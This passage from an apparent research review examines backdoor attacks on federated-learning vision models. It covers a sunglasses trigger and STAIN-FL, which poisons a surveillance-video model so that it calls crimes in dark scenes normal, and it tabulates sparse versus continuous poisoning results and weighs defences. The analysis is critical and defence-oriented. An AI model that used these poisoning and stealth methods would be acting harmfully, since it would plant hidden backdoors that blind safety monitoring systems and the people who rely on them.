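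It is also unclear whether real sunglasses would activate the backdoor. An image-editing model added the sunglasses to both the training and the test images, so the classifier may have learned traces of the editing as well as the sunglasses. A test on unedited photographs of people wearing sunglasses would show how much the sunglasses matter.

### Dim light in surveillance video

*STAIN-FL* (August 2026) uses a trigger that requires no added object. The model detects crimes and accidents in surveillance video, and the attacker trains it to classify them as normal when the scene is dark. One of the four clients was malicious and held 38% of the clients' videos. The paper also proposes indoor scenes and crowds as triggers, but tests only low light.

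It compares sparse attacks, in which the attacker poisons intermittently, with continuous ones. FedProx is a variant of federated averaging that discourages local models from moving far from the global one. The figures are averages over five versions of each attack:

| Attack | Aggregation | Loss of clean accuracy | Peak ASR | Later rounds with ASR of at least 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
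| Sparse | FedAvg | 1.66% | 56.7% | 2.6 |
| Continuous | FedAvg | 7.51% | 77.1% | 7.6 |
| Sparse | FedProx | 1.03% | 54.2% | 2.0 |
| Continuous | FedProx | 4.23% | 72.6% | 5.8 |

Attacking less often weakened the backdoor but preserved more clean accuracy. The backdoor was also less durable than its peak suggests, since the sparse attack under FedAvg fell to 50% in fewer than three rounds after poisoning stopped.

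The same attack's ASR stayed at or above 25% for an average of 336 later rounds. The backdoor may not have survived that long, because ASR here is the share of dark crime and accident videos that the model misses, and an unattacked model might also miss a quarter of them. The paper's tables don't give the unattacked model's miss rate.

*STAIN-FL* measures stealth only by clean accuracy and does not test its attack against norm clipping, update filters or input checks. Like Neurotoxin, the attack changes only rarely updated weights, and some filters stopped Neurotoxin in image experiments, so an update filter might help here too. But a filter might also reject honest clients' updates, because there are only four clients and their data differ greatly.

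This trigger would be hard to detect by checking inputs because dark footage is normal at night. Testing accuracy separately on dark videos could work better. Suppose 19 of the 380 videos in the server's test set show crimes or accidents in the dark, and the backdoor raises the share of those 19 that the model misses from 25% to 57%. That adds about six errors, which lowers overall accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points but lowers accuracy on those 19 videos by 32 points.
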